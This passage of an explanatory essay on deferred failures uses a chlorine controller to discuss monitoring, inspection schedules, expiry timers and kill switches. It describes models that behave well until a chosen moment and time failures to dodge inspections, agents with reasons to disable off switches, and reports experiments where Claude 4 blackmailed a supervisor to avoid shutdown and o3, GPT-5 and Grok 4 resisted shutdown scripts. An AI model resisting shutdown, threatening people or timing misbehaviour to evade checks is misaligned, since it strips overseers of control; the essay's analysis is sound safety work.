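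This depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the irreversible act. For a related result in their opening chapter, Nagaraj and Lee assume that review cannot intercept it, which already grants most of the conclusion. At the works, whether that assumption holds depends partly on the design. Review cannot intercept a command to open the valve fully if the controller drives the valve directly, but it can if every command to open the valve beyond 80% waits 30 seconds for an independent check.

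The result therefore applies mainly to monitors that operate after the act. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only measures taken beforehand can lower the hazard itself, and that removing a dangerous ability protects against systems of any future capability. At the works, this could mean fitting a limiter to the valve or using a chlorine tank too small to poison the town.

### A learner that asks less and less often

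Constant supervision takes a lot of work, most of it on decisions that nobody doubts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would, and refers the decision to her when it is unsure what she would do. Its training never formally ends, but the referrals, called *queries*, become rarer. Suppose the demonstrator is the works' most experienced operator, and the program is learning how she sets the chlorine dose.

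1. The program keeps a list of models of the operator, each with a weight that depends on its starting weight and on how well it has predicted her choices so far.
2. At each step it considers only the models with enough weight. A parameter α sets the cutoff, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives to that action.
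4. It acts with these probabilities. They add up to less than one if the models disagree, and with the remaining probability it queries the operator.

If one model gives a 70% chance that she will raise the dose and a 30% chance that she will leave it alone, and another gives 40% and 60%, the program has a 40% chance of raising the dose, a 30% chance of leaving it alone and a 30% chance of asking her.

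In this scheme, a deferred failure could be a model that predicts the operator perfectly for years and then, at a chosen moment, predicts that she will shut off the chlorine. If an accurate model is also under consideration, it gives that action a probability close to zero. The program therefore almost never shuts off the chlorine by itself, and queries the operator instead. The treacherous model's long record of success does not prevent this query, because the program responds to the models' disagreement before it acts.

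Let θₜ be the probability of a query at step t, k the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of the accurate model. Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over possible histories,

Σ θₜ³ ≤ k(24/w + 12)/α³.

Since the sum of the cubes is finite, queries must become rarer, but they may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and 20,000 after a hundred million. If a bad event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the operator making every decision, another theorem bounds its probability under the program.

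The guarantees hold only if the list includes an accurate model of the operator. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real person. The accurate model stays under consideration throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so the programmers must estimate w and set α well below it. The theorem about bad events also requires the plant to respond to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. A saboteur who interfered only with doses the program chose would break this condition.

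Cohen and colleagues also tested the program on a toy problem, recommending restaurants to three fussy clients. The list contained about half a million models, and each run lasted 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, the program made an average of 487 queries, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the program referred roughly 4% of the real decisions. If all models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of the cubes in this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in 32,768 steps. The bound is therefore too loose to help a water works estimate how many queries to expect.

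### Models that wait for their moment

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post in which Cohen presented the paper, led to a long exchange about models that behave well until a chosen moment. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a hard case with N models, one of them accurate, and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action and only the accurate model disagrees. At each of the others, a different wrong model is the only one to disagree. Because the program cannot determine whether the single model or the majority is right, it has to query at every decision, which means a million queries for a million models.

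Cohen accepted the reasoning but thought the case far-fetched. He argued that most wrong models mispredict the demonstrator early and often, so each answer removes a large share of them. Models that deliberately wait would tend to choose the same moments, because some moments are much better for doing harm, and a single query would then expose all the models that err together. Spreading out their errors would wear down the demonstrator, but only the models that strike later would benefit, so no model would gain by going first.

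Christiano replied that a capable model would avoid any moment at which a query was almost certain. If a billion capable models were waiting and the demonstrator would answer only a billion queries, the program's owners should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity for it would cause. The paper acknowledges the problem of models that err one after another. It suggests letting the demonstrator make all the decisions for an initial period, but this removes few models if most of them behave almost identically during that period.

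Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a simpler method for a demonstrator whose choices involve no chance. The treacherous models start with a combined weight of at most ε, and the accurate model starts with a weight of at least δ. When there are two possible actions, the program acts without querying the demonstrator only if one action leads by more than ε, which is more support than the treacherous models could provide, or if no remaining model supports the other. The program then makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, or about 1,010 if ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million.

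Christiano agreed with the formula but thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require about 10³⁰ queries, far more than anyone could answer. Kosoy was more hopeful but granted that ε and δ are hard to determine. They therefore disagreed about how much simpler a treacherous model is than an accurate one, and neither had a way to measure that.

Christiano also asked whether it is always safe for the program to wait for an answer. At the works, the chlorine has to keep flowing while the operator decides, so the scheme needs a safe default dose. It also requires the works to run the learning program itself. A manufacturer that delivers a sealed controller does not supply a list of competing models, and a trigger in the controller's software would bypass any list the controller contained.

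### The hundred-year limit

Endless monitoring needs an institution that keeps funding it, and the people who run it today cannot promise what their successors will do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Institutional requirements* limits reliance on such institutions at land disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste. After the operator hands a site over to the government body that owns the land, the owner must control access, monitor the environment and inspect the site, but nobody may rely on these controls for more than 100 years from the handover.

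The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* apply a similar limit to spent nuclear fuel, high-level waste, and transuranic waste at sites outside the Commission's authority. Operators should maintain active controls for as long as practicable and must monitor the site after disposal. But assessments of whether the waste will stay isolated may not rely on active controls for more than 100 years after disposal.

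Regulators therefore require both monitoring and a design that will be safe without it. *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies this approach to low-level waste. Class A and Class B waste decays enough within 100 years to present an acceptable hazard to someone who later digs or builds on the site without knowing what is there. Class C waste takes longer, so operators must bury it deeper or cover it with a barrier, such as concrete, that should last 500 years. Waste that would still be too dangerous after 500 years generally cannot be buried near the surface. The regulations also require a buffer zone around the waste, where monitors can detect escaping material early enough for people to respond. In the controller's terms, the buffer zone makes H longer.

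Arithmetic supports some limit. If there is a 1% chance each year that money, staff or records fail permanently, the chance of unbroken control is 37% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. Shorter interruptions are more common. The Commission's web page for the 100-year rule has carried a notice that a lapse in government funding had shut down all but the agency's critical work.

Radioactive waste becomes less dangerous while people guard it, so a century of monitoring can be enough. But a trigger in a controller does not decay. The controller may be just as dangerous in year 100 as on the day after its trial, so the works cannot plan to watch until the danger has passed. It can copy the concrete cover by fitting a limiter to the valve, which works whether or not anyone is on shift. If the managers expect budget cuts to remove the extra operators after ten quiet years, they should set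 the valve's limits now on the assumption that nobody will be watching in year eleven.

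## Testing again at intervals

Few water works could afford extra operators for as long as they use a controller. Recertification is a cheaper plan, in which the extra operators leave after the trial and inspectors test the controller once a year, and the works keeps it only if it passes. But each examination is also a finite window, so a generator that can delay failure until after the first trial can probably do the same in a second.

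Suppose the inspectors repeat the 90-day trial at the start of the second year. If the deferred failure would stop the chlorine altogether, staff at the works would notice it without inspectors. A year of ordinary service has already ruled out every trigger date in that year, and ordinary service would rule out the next 90 days as well as a second trial would. The inspectors could respond faster if the chlorine stopped during their visit, but a generator that knows about the visit can set the failure for a date outside those 90 days.

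Repeating the same search for a trigger adds little either. A clean result from the Microsoft scanner for language models, as calculated earlier, lowers a 1% suspicion to about 0.12%. If a second scan missed triggers independently of the first, it would lower the suspicion to about 0.015%. But neither the scanner nor the model has changed, so repeated scans will probably miss the same triggers and leave the suspicion near 0.12%. A second test adds evidence only if it could detect a trigger that the first one missed.

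### What can change between examinations

Inspectors' tools and knowledge improve while the artifact stays the same. A company that checked its software against lists of known threats in 2024 would have found nothing wrong with the nine sabotaged NuGet packages. The same check in December 2025, after Socket had published its findings, would have identified them if the company had a record of what it had installed.

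The works may also learn something about the generator. Suppose a controller from the same contractor fails in another town on day 400, a week after the staff there stopped watching it. The works might reasonably raise its suspicion of its own controller from 1% to 20%, although nobody has touched that controller. The works could act on such news at any time, but a scheduled examination makes someone responsible for looking for it.

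Some failures have already begun without anyone noticing. An emergency valve may have jammed months ago, and nobody will find out until an emergency or an inspection. Maintenance engineers call this a *hidden failure*, and regular inspection is a good way to catch it.

Recertification also requires a named person to approve another year of use. Without that requirement, the controller stays in use unless someone objects, and the people who bought it may have left. The approval is a weaker check if the works has scrapped the old controller by then, because inspectors who know that the town cannot manage without the new one will be reluctant to fail it.

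An examination can also introduce new risks. If the contractor installs an update during the visit, the works has a new artifact that has not been tested for any length of time.

### How often to look for a hidden failure

Suppose a faulty sensor makes the controller add slightly too much chlorine. The water stays safe to drink, but the excess corrodes the pipes until somebody finds the fault. Let c be the cost of an inspection, r the number of such failures per year, d the yearly loss from an undetected failure, and t the years between inspections.

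Inspections cost c/t per year. A failure that starts at a random moment waits t/2 on average for the next inspection, so it costs dt/2, and failures cost rdt/2 per year. *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* counts the lost time in the same way, from the failure to the inspection that finds it. The total yearly cost is

c/t + rdt/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −c/t² + rd/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

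t = √(2c/(rd)).

Suppose an inspection costs $10,000, a failure occurs once in ten years on average, and an undetected failure costs $200,000 a year. The best interval between inspections is then √(2 × 10,000 / (0.1 × 200,000)), or one year.

| Interval | Inspections per year | Undetected failures per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $40,000 | $2,500 | $42,500 |
| 6 months | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
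| 1 year | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 years | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

The works doesn't need very accurate estimates. If failures came four times as often as estimated, the best interval would be six months, but inspecting once a year would cost only 25% more.

The formula assumes that every inspection finds any failure present, that failures are rare within one interval, and that r stays constant. For equipment that wears out, r rises with age, so the interval should shrink. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) therefore recalculates the interval after each inspection from the ages of the components, and adds the cost of replacing them. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) compares a single fixed interval with separate schedules for different groups of compartments. The separate schedules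 had the lower expected cost, and both plans were much cheaper than current practice.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The term rdt/2 describes losses that build up until an inspector arrives. If the failure does all its damage D at once, as when the controller releases a lethal dose of chlorine, the yearly cost is c/t + rD. Inspections don't reduce the loss in this case, so the cheapest plan on this formula is never to inspect.

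Inspectors can prevent sudden damage only by finding its cause beforehand. A crack in a pipe grows before the pipe bursts, so frequent visits improve the chance of seeing it in time. A stored trigger date looks the same on day 1 as on day 199. A tool that can recognise it could find it on the first visit, and a tool that can't will not do better on the tenth. (A running counter does change, which is why Bomberman could find one.)

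The formula also fails if the generator knows the schedule. A failure that starts the day after an inspection lasts for the whole interval instead of half of it, so the yearly cost becomes c/t + rdt. With the same figures, the best interval falls to about eight and a half months and the yearly cost rises to about $28,300. The new formula still treats r as fixed, although a deliberate generator decides how often to cause a failure.

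A failure that can stop by itself is harder to catch. If the controller overdoses for eleven months of the year and doses correctly for the month around each inspection, the inspectors never find the fault. Halving the interval wouldn't help if the controller had the new dates.

### Fixed and unannounced visits

Unannounced visits hide those dates from the generator, but if the gaps between visits are regular, it can soon predict the next one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a "memoryless" plan, in which the chance of an inspection at any moment doesn't depend on earlier inspections. Seeing an inspector leave an hour ago would tell someone nothing about when the next one will arrive. The paper's example has five inspectors and an average gap of five days between visits, and it excludes any plan whose gaps fail a statistical test for this kind of randomness.

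This randomness makes accidental failures harder to catch. If visits are memoryless and come once a year on average, the average time from the start of a failure to the next visit is also a year, whenever the failure begins, because a failure is more likely to start in a long gap between visits than in a short one.

| Failure | Known visit once a year | Memoryless visits, once a year on average |
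|---|---|---|
| Accidental, lasts until found | Found after 6 months on average | Found after 12 months on average |
| Deliberate, lasts until found | Found after up to 12 months | Found after 12 months on average |
| Deliberate, lasts one month | Never found | 8% chance of being found |

In the example, the best memoryless plan for accidental failures costs about $28,300 a year, compared with $20,000 for fixed visits. The works pays the extra $8,300 for some chance of catching a generator that would otherwise time its failures to avoid inspections. Memoryless visits may also deter such a generator, if the chance of being caught stays above the threshold worked out earlier. A reasonable compromise is a thorough examination on a known date each year, with short unannounced checks in between.

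Surprise inspections don't help much while a failure is dormant. An inspector who arrives unannounced on day 150 finds the same correctly working controller as one who made an appointment. To find out before day 200 how the controller will behave that day, the inspector has to change something the controller uses as a trigger.

### Moving the clock

In nuclear arms control, for example, inspectors need a radiation detector to check that a warhead is genuine. The country that owns the warhead, the host, will insist on examining the detector first in case it records secrets, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to send their own equipment 30 days ahead, and the host stored it between uses.

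Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, propose the following check.

1. Before handing over the detector, the inspector runs it with randomly chosen settings, including the time on its clock, and records the results. The settings stay secret.
2. The host examines the detector and may tamper with it.
3. The two sides measure the warhead together at an agreed time.
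4. The inspector takes the detector back and repeats the first test with exactly the same settings. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably tampered with it.

The demonstration used an attack written for an inspection due on a Friday between 2 and 3 p.m. During that hour the altered software duplicated a random 10% of the gamma-ray counts, so a warhead with a tenth of its radioactive material missing would look complete. The attack changed a software library rather than the measurement program, so checking that program's code would not have revealed it.

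The test consisted of 100 measurements of a weak caesium source, each lasting 30 seconds, with the clock set to a random time between 1 and 4 p.m. About a third of these times therefore fell within the hour of the attack. None of the 100 repeat measurements raised an alarm with the original software, but 38 did with the altered software, because it added counts even though the source had not weakened.

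In a second attack, the software compared the total count with an expected number and added or removed counts to make up the difference. This time the inspector varied detector settings other than the clock, which changed the total and triggered the attack. The test raised alarms in 70 of the 100 measurements. Vavrek and colleagues had to double the alarm threshold for this test, probably because the detector's sensitivity had drifted. Even with the higher threshold, one measurement with the original software raised an apparent false alarm.

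The first result depends on the inspector knowing roughly which hours to try, which is possible because the attack has to be active during the agreed inspection. If the attack could fall in any hour of the year, 100 random clock settings would have about a 1% chance of hitting it. A 95% chance would take about 26,000 measurements, which at 30 seconds each is about nine days of continuous testing.

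Vavrek and colleagues compare the detector with its own behaviour before anyone tampered with it. The works may have no such baseline for the chlorine controller, because a generator can build the trigger in before the works receives it. Repeating a test with the same settings would then give the same results, since the trigger was there from the start. The works would instead have to compare different dates, giving the controller identical flow and chlorine readings with the clock set to today, next month and ten years ahead. A controller without a trigger should choose the same dose each time unless it has a good reason to use the date.

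A test like this could expose a stored date quickly. With the clock set to 2040, each query to one of the sabotaged NuGet database packages would have had a one-in-five chance of causing a crash, so 20 queries would have had about a 99% chance of causing at least one. But Sharp7Extend, the package for industrial controllers, would have stopped causing crashes in June 2028, so a tester who tried only 2040 would have missed them. Testers therefore need to try several dates, including the present.

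Moving the clock forward can't set off a failure that depends on running time, a count of alarms or a message from the contractor. Resets before the tested age can keep a running-time counter from reaching its trigger, but the clock test neither finds nor disables that counter. If the controller also receives the date from the plant's network, the inspector has to change both clocks, and a capable artifact might recognise a sudden jump of ten years as a test.

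Some triggers combine the date with another condition. Vavrek and colleagues describe an attack that starts only when the detector identifies weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Their caesium source would never trigger it, whatever the time on the clock, so the inspector might need samples of the real materials. Malicious code could also delete itself after the warhead measurement, so they suggest running the second test before that measurement as well, if the treaty allows it.

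### Ten years for reactors, five for medicines

Existing recertification rules mostly deal with wear, new knowledge and honest mistakes. The EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, requires operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear installation at least every ten years. The review must consider ageing, operating experience, recent research and changes in international standards, so it does more than repeat the original licensing tests. Operators test equipment such as emergency pumps separately and far more often, because ten years is much too long to leave a jammed pump undiscovered.

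The EU is moving away from five-year authorisations for new medicines. Under the existing rules, a new medicine's first authorisation lasts five years. The regulator then weighs its benefits and risks again, and a renewed authorisation normally has no end date. Under the new pharmaceutical legislation, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), authorisations will have unlimited validity by default from the start. The legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). But most of the reforms apply only 24 months later, and existing rules continue in the meantime, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

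Medical devices have a stricter cycle, with certificates that must be renewed at least every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this limit, a change the industry had long demanded (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Certificates would stay valid indefinitely unless the certifying body had a reason to limit them, such as missing clinical data. Mondaq reports that periodic reviews would continue and would cover advances in the state of the art, with their extent depending on the device's risk class.

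The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) supports the change and calls the five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck. *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), a position paper from the consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the first certificate last no more than five years and become open-ended only after a successful reassessment.

The five-year limit was still in force in early December 2026. On 3 December, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the full Parliament was due to vote later that month, before negotiations with the member states.

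The industry has a fair point that repeating the same assessment every five years adds little protection against deferred failure. Reviews that use new methods would keep most of the benefit of reassessment. But an open-ended certificate continues unless someone acts to withdraw it, so regular decisions about renewal would no longer be required. BEUC's proposal would require one such decision. The committee also wants to exempt some device updates from complete reassessment. That may be sensible for honest manufacturers, but a dishonest one could easily use an update to add a trigger to a device that has already passed.

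Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. These audits examine the developers rather than their models. An auditor might find that a company has poor control over who can alter its training data, which would be a reason to suspect every model trained on that data. A clean audit would lower the suspicion that someone at the company had planted a trigger, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model had not developed a plan of its own.

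## Expiry dates and kill switches

A controller that fails its yearly examination stays in service until someone removes it. With an expiry date, the controller stops on that date unless someone renews its permission, so it stops even if everyone has forgotten about it. A kill switch can stop the controller on any day, but only if somebody notices a problem, decides to act and reaches the controller in time.

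### A timer that needs a signed ticket

In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) built a form of expiry for cheap networked devices such as sensors and traffic lights. The owner manages these devices from a central server, the *hub*. An attacker who takes over a device can make it refuse updates, and nobody can visit thousands of scattered devices to reset them by hand. The design therefore uses an *authenticated watchdog timer*, an idea from earlier research. An ordinary watchdog timer restarts a device when its software crashes and stops sending regular signals. The authenticated version accepts only signals that the hub has signed.

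1. When the device starts, a small piece of protected code sets the timer and then lets the ordinary software run.
2. Before the time is up, the ordinary software gets a fresh random number from the protected code and sends it to the hub.
3. If the hub is satisfied with the device, it returns a *deferral ticket*, which contains the same number and the hub's digital signature.
4. The protected code checks the ticket and restarts the countdown. An old ticket would contain the wrong number.
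5. If no valid ticket arrives, the device resets. The protected code then runs first, and it installs clean software from the hub if necessary.

The timer runs in a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot enter. The protected code also controls access to the memory and power settings that recovery depends on.

Huber and colleagues assume that the core of the protected code cannot be compromised, that the hardware works as specified, that attackers have no physical access, and that the hub is secure. They also assume that an attacker can block the connection only for a limited time, and cite evidence that such attacks typically last less than 48 hours. These assumptions suit an owner who trusts the manufacturer and fears outsiders. If the generator also wrote the protected code or made the chip, the owner has no good reason to make the first two assumptions.

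The prototype ran a traffic-light program and a temperature logger on a small processor. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time, and fetching one a day used 0.001%. The protection added about 1.5 seconds to a normal start, and a restart that installed new software took less than 16 seconds. These measurements show that the timer adds little overhead. The argument for its security is a discussion of six kinds of attack, and the design relies on other tools to detect compromised devices.

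### Expiry and tested age

Expiry limits how long users are exposed to an artifact. Suppose the chlorine controller has a 2% chance of a dangerous failure each year. The chance of at least one failure is 33% over 20 years, but about 10% if the controller expires after five. But the works still needs to treat its water for the other 15 years. If it buys three more controllers with the same risk, the chance of a failure over the 20 years is again 33%.

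Whether expiry prevents a deferred failure depends on how the controller's permitted operating time compares with its tested age of 90 days. If it is permitted to run for a year, a counter set for day 200 triggers the failure with 165 days left. If it has to stop after 80 days of operation, the counter never reaches day 200. The works could then start a fresh copy, as in the resets described earlier, and the same conditions would apply.

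Devices lose this protection if they can renew without a reset. In the Lazarus design, every deferral ticket postpones the reset, so a device that always receives its ticket could run continuously for years. To keep devices within their tested age, the hub would have to refuse a ticket to any device that had run for 80 days, however well it had behaved.

### Renewal by habit

A hub that issues daily tickets to 1,000 devices signs 365,000 tickets a year. Nobody can review them all, so in practice a program signs each one unless there is a reason to refuse. This reverses the default again, because a device stays in service until someone notices a problem and tells the hub to stop signing. The expiry has in effect become a kill switch. It has an advantage over most kill switches because the hub can stop a hijacked device by no longer answering it, without having to get a command through.

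Yearly renewals give people time to make a real decision, but they may still renew out of habit. After nine quiet years, the tenth renewal probably looks like a formality. The works could require new evidence each time, such as a result from a method inspectors had not used before, and let the permission lapse if nobody provides any.

Ticket length also involves a trade-off. If tickets last 24 hours, an attack that blocks the connection for two days stops every controller. If they last a week, a controller may keep running for up to a week after the hub stops signing.

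### When something essential stops

A vending machine can stop without hurting anyone, but if the chlorine controller simply stops, the expiry causes the failure that the works wanted to avoid. A lost signing key or an official on holiday could be enough to trigger it.

Suppose a yearly renewal has a 0.5% chance of lapsing by accident. Over ten renewals, the chance of at least one accidental stop is about 4.9%. If the works estimates a 1% chance of deferred failure, and both events would do the same harm, expiry makes matters worse even if it prevents every deferred failure.

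The works can improve this comparison by making the stop less harmful. Huber and colleagues suggest that a device could start a minimal version of its software while the hub is unreachable. The equivalent at the works might be a simple pump that adds a fixed, safe dose of chlorine until staff bring a replacement controller into service. Someone other than the generator should supply the pump, since a generator that hid a trigger in the controller could hide one in the pump too.

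### What a known end date does to the generator

A generator can always postpone a controller's failure by another month if the controller has no end date. If the controller will stop for good after 36 months, any failure the generator causes has to happen before then.

If the extra operators stay for all 36 months, the generator must either cause the failure while they are watching or give up. This is the best outcome for the works, but the works has to pay for close monitoring throughout the controller's life. If the operators leave after three months, the generator still has 33 months in which to cause the failure unwatched. The end date then brings forward only failures that the generator would otherwise have planned for the fourth year or later.

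An end date may also concentrate failures in the last months, because the generator has less and less to lose. As explained earlier, the generator expects to gain from failing if the chance of being watched is below m = G/(G + L), where G is the gain from an unwatched failure and L is the penalty for a watched one. Suppose an unwatched failure is worth 6 to a contractor, and the only penalty for a watched one is losing the rest of a service contract worth 1 a month. L then equals the number of months left.

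| Months left on the contract | Chance of being watched needed to deter a failure |
|---|---|
| 54 | 10% |
| 24 | 20% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

Spot checks on a tenth of days would deter this contractor at first but not later. If the works brought back the extra operators only for the final month, the contractor could act in the month before. The works would have to raise the rate of checks steadily as the contract neared its end, or add a penalty that outlasts the contract, such as a deposit returned years later.

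This all assumes the end date is firm. If a contractor expects the works to renew the permission every year, it has no last month to plan around, so routine renewal weakens the effect on incentives too.

Retiring the controller at random shortens the horizon without creating a known last month. Suppose the works rolls a 20-sided die every month and retires the controller if it rolls a one. The gain from failing would then have to grow by about 5.4% a month, instead of 0.1%, to justify waiting for the patient generator described earlier. The works would need a new controller every 20 months on average, and each would need its own trial. If the same generator produced all of them, retiring one might not disrupt the generator's plan at all.

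### What a kill switch needs

Someone other than the generator should build the kill switch. If the contractor supplies a stop button with the controller, the button is part of the artifact, and the works has no more reason to trust it than to trust the controller.

Like a reset, the switch should work without relying on the controller's own software. A separate relay can cut power to the controller while a spring moves the valve to a safe position.

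Staff need to test the switch on the installed plant at regular intervals, because a jammed relay goes unnoticed until someone uses the switch. But a successful test on a controller that is behaving well doesn't show that the switch would stop one that resisted, because that depends on how independent the switch is of the controller.

A kill switch has to reach every copy. Removing a sabotaged package from a public registry prevents new downloads but doesn't disable copies that companies have already installed.

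Finally, the switch has to act before serious harm occurs, even after the detection delay. Deciding to use it may take the longest, because an operator who cuts off a town's treatment over a false alarm will have to explain it, and so may wait for a second reading.

If staff at the works are 90% sure that each of these five conditions holds, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 59% sure that all five hold.

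### Measured failures in microbes

Biologists build kill switches into engineered microbes, using genetic circuits meant to kill the cells if they leave the laboratory, factory or patient. They have measured how often the switches fail by the *escape rate*, the share of cells that survive and grow when the switch should have killed them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends a rate below one in 100 million.

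Some of these switches are expiries in the sense used here. *'Deadman' and 'Passcode' microbial kill switches for bacterial containment* (Chan, Lee et al., 2015) describes two that keep bacteria alive only while certain chemicals are present. A Deadman cell produces a toxin unless a specific chemical prevents it, and a Passcode cell needs the right combination of several chemicals. James Collins, who led the research, says the Deadman switch was inspired by brakes on old trains, which required constant contact from the driver (MIT News, *"Kill switches" shut down engineered bacteria*).

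Lamb, Rosenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies*, tested a similar switch in yeast, using camphor to keep the toxin off. In most strains with one set of chromosomes, practically all the cells had escaped by the time of the test. In strains with two sets, and two copies of the whole switch, the median escape rate was much lower, at about 8 in a million for a laboratory strain and 36 in a million for a strain from the Brazilian ethanol industry. These rates are still about 800 and 3,600 times the NIH limit.

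The cells escape through mutation. A cell with a broken switch survives and multiplies while its neighbours die. Lamb and colleagues sequenced seven escaped strains that had two sets of chromosomes and found damage to the switch in four of them. The other three had intact switches but mutations elsewhere.

The length of observation also affected the results. The first escapes appeared after about 32 hours in one group of cultures and about 68 hours in another. Earlier studies had reported that the same toxin killed very effectively, but they measured this over less than 24 hours, which would have been too short to see escapes in either group. Bisson (2025) notes in *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* that the NIH limit may be arbitrary, because the measured rate depends on how long researchers wait for escapes. Bisson also thinks that an escape rate of zero may be impossible.

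*Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a switch that makes a probiotic strain of the bacterium *E. coli* cut its own DNA when dosed with a chemical. The best early versions left between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 alive. The number of survivors was lowest after an hour and a half but had risen an hour later, probably because cells with broken switches were multiplying.

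The team then added spare copies of the parts that had mutated most often, which reduced survival to less than one in 400 million. This version relied on an antibiotic to make the cells keep part of the switch, so the team moved a gene that the cells cannot live without onto the same piece of DNA and adjusted the switch to restore its killing power. The redesigned switch still killed efficiently after 28 days of growth, or 224 generations. Such tests matter because a switch may go unused for days while the microbes continue to mutate, as Washington University in St. Louis' *Moon develops targeted, reliable, long-lasting kill switch* explains.

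Kill switches also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* reports a system that fewer than one in ten billion cells escaped under laboratory conditions. After the bacteria passed through the guts of mice, an estimated one in ten million escaped, ten times the NIH limit.

Measured escape rates also depend on what researchers count. *Microbiome-guided rhizosphere engineering for sustainable remediation of agricultural soil contaminants* describes a switch whose escape rate was several orders of magnitude higher when researchers measured surviving genes instead of growing colonies. The switch had stopped the cells from multiplying, but much of the engineered DNA remained intact. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* says the field has no standard way of characterising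 escapes, which makes switches hard to compare. For a similar reason, *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* warns against multiplying escape rates from different organisms and tests to estimate how well several safeguards would work together.

A switch that just meets the NIH limit would still leave about 10,000 survivors in a culture of a trillion cells. Chlorine controllers don't multiply or mutate, so these rates don't apply to them directly, but something similar could happen in a large fleet. If a switch causes too many false stops, some operators will disconnect it, and their controllers will stay in service while others keep stopping.

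### An off switch that an AI agent could disable

Yeast cells escape by accident, but an AI agent may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a proposed action without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or wait and let the human either approve the action or switch it off.

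Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because she approves the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the robot never does worse by waiting for such a human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

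If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 40%. In this example, that threshold equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is harmful. A robot that is 99% sure of its action would therefore bypass a human who makes mistakes 5% of the time, and a robot that is certain of the action's value waits only if it thinks the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

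*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. But all of this assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. An honest designer could use the result to build a safer controller, but it does not protect the works from a generator that has given its controller a different goal.

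*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it stays on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the off button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, and not about whether it has interfered with the button.

Nayebi's design drops that assumption. The agent scores its actions on five measures, with waiting for the human ranked first, keeping the off switch usable second, and doing the task well last. The measures are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits when it can, even if the human makes mistakes. If the agent has learned the measures imperfectly, the chance of a violation is limited by the size of the errors. These guarantees apply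 only to agents built this way, so the works would still have to establish that the controller it received was one of them.

### Shutdown experiments

Two recent experiments tested how existing AI models react to being shut down. Thorstad describes one from 2025 in which Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

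Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt explained that shutdown took priority over the current task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

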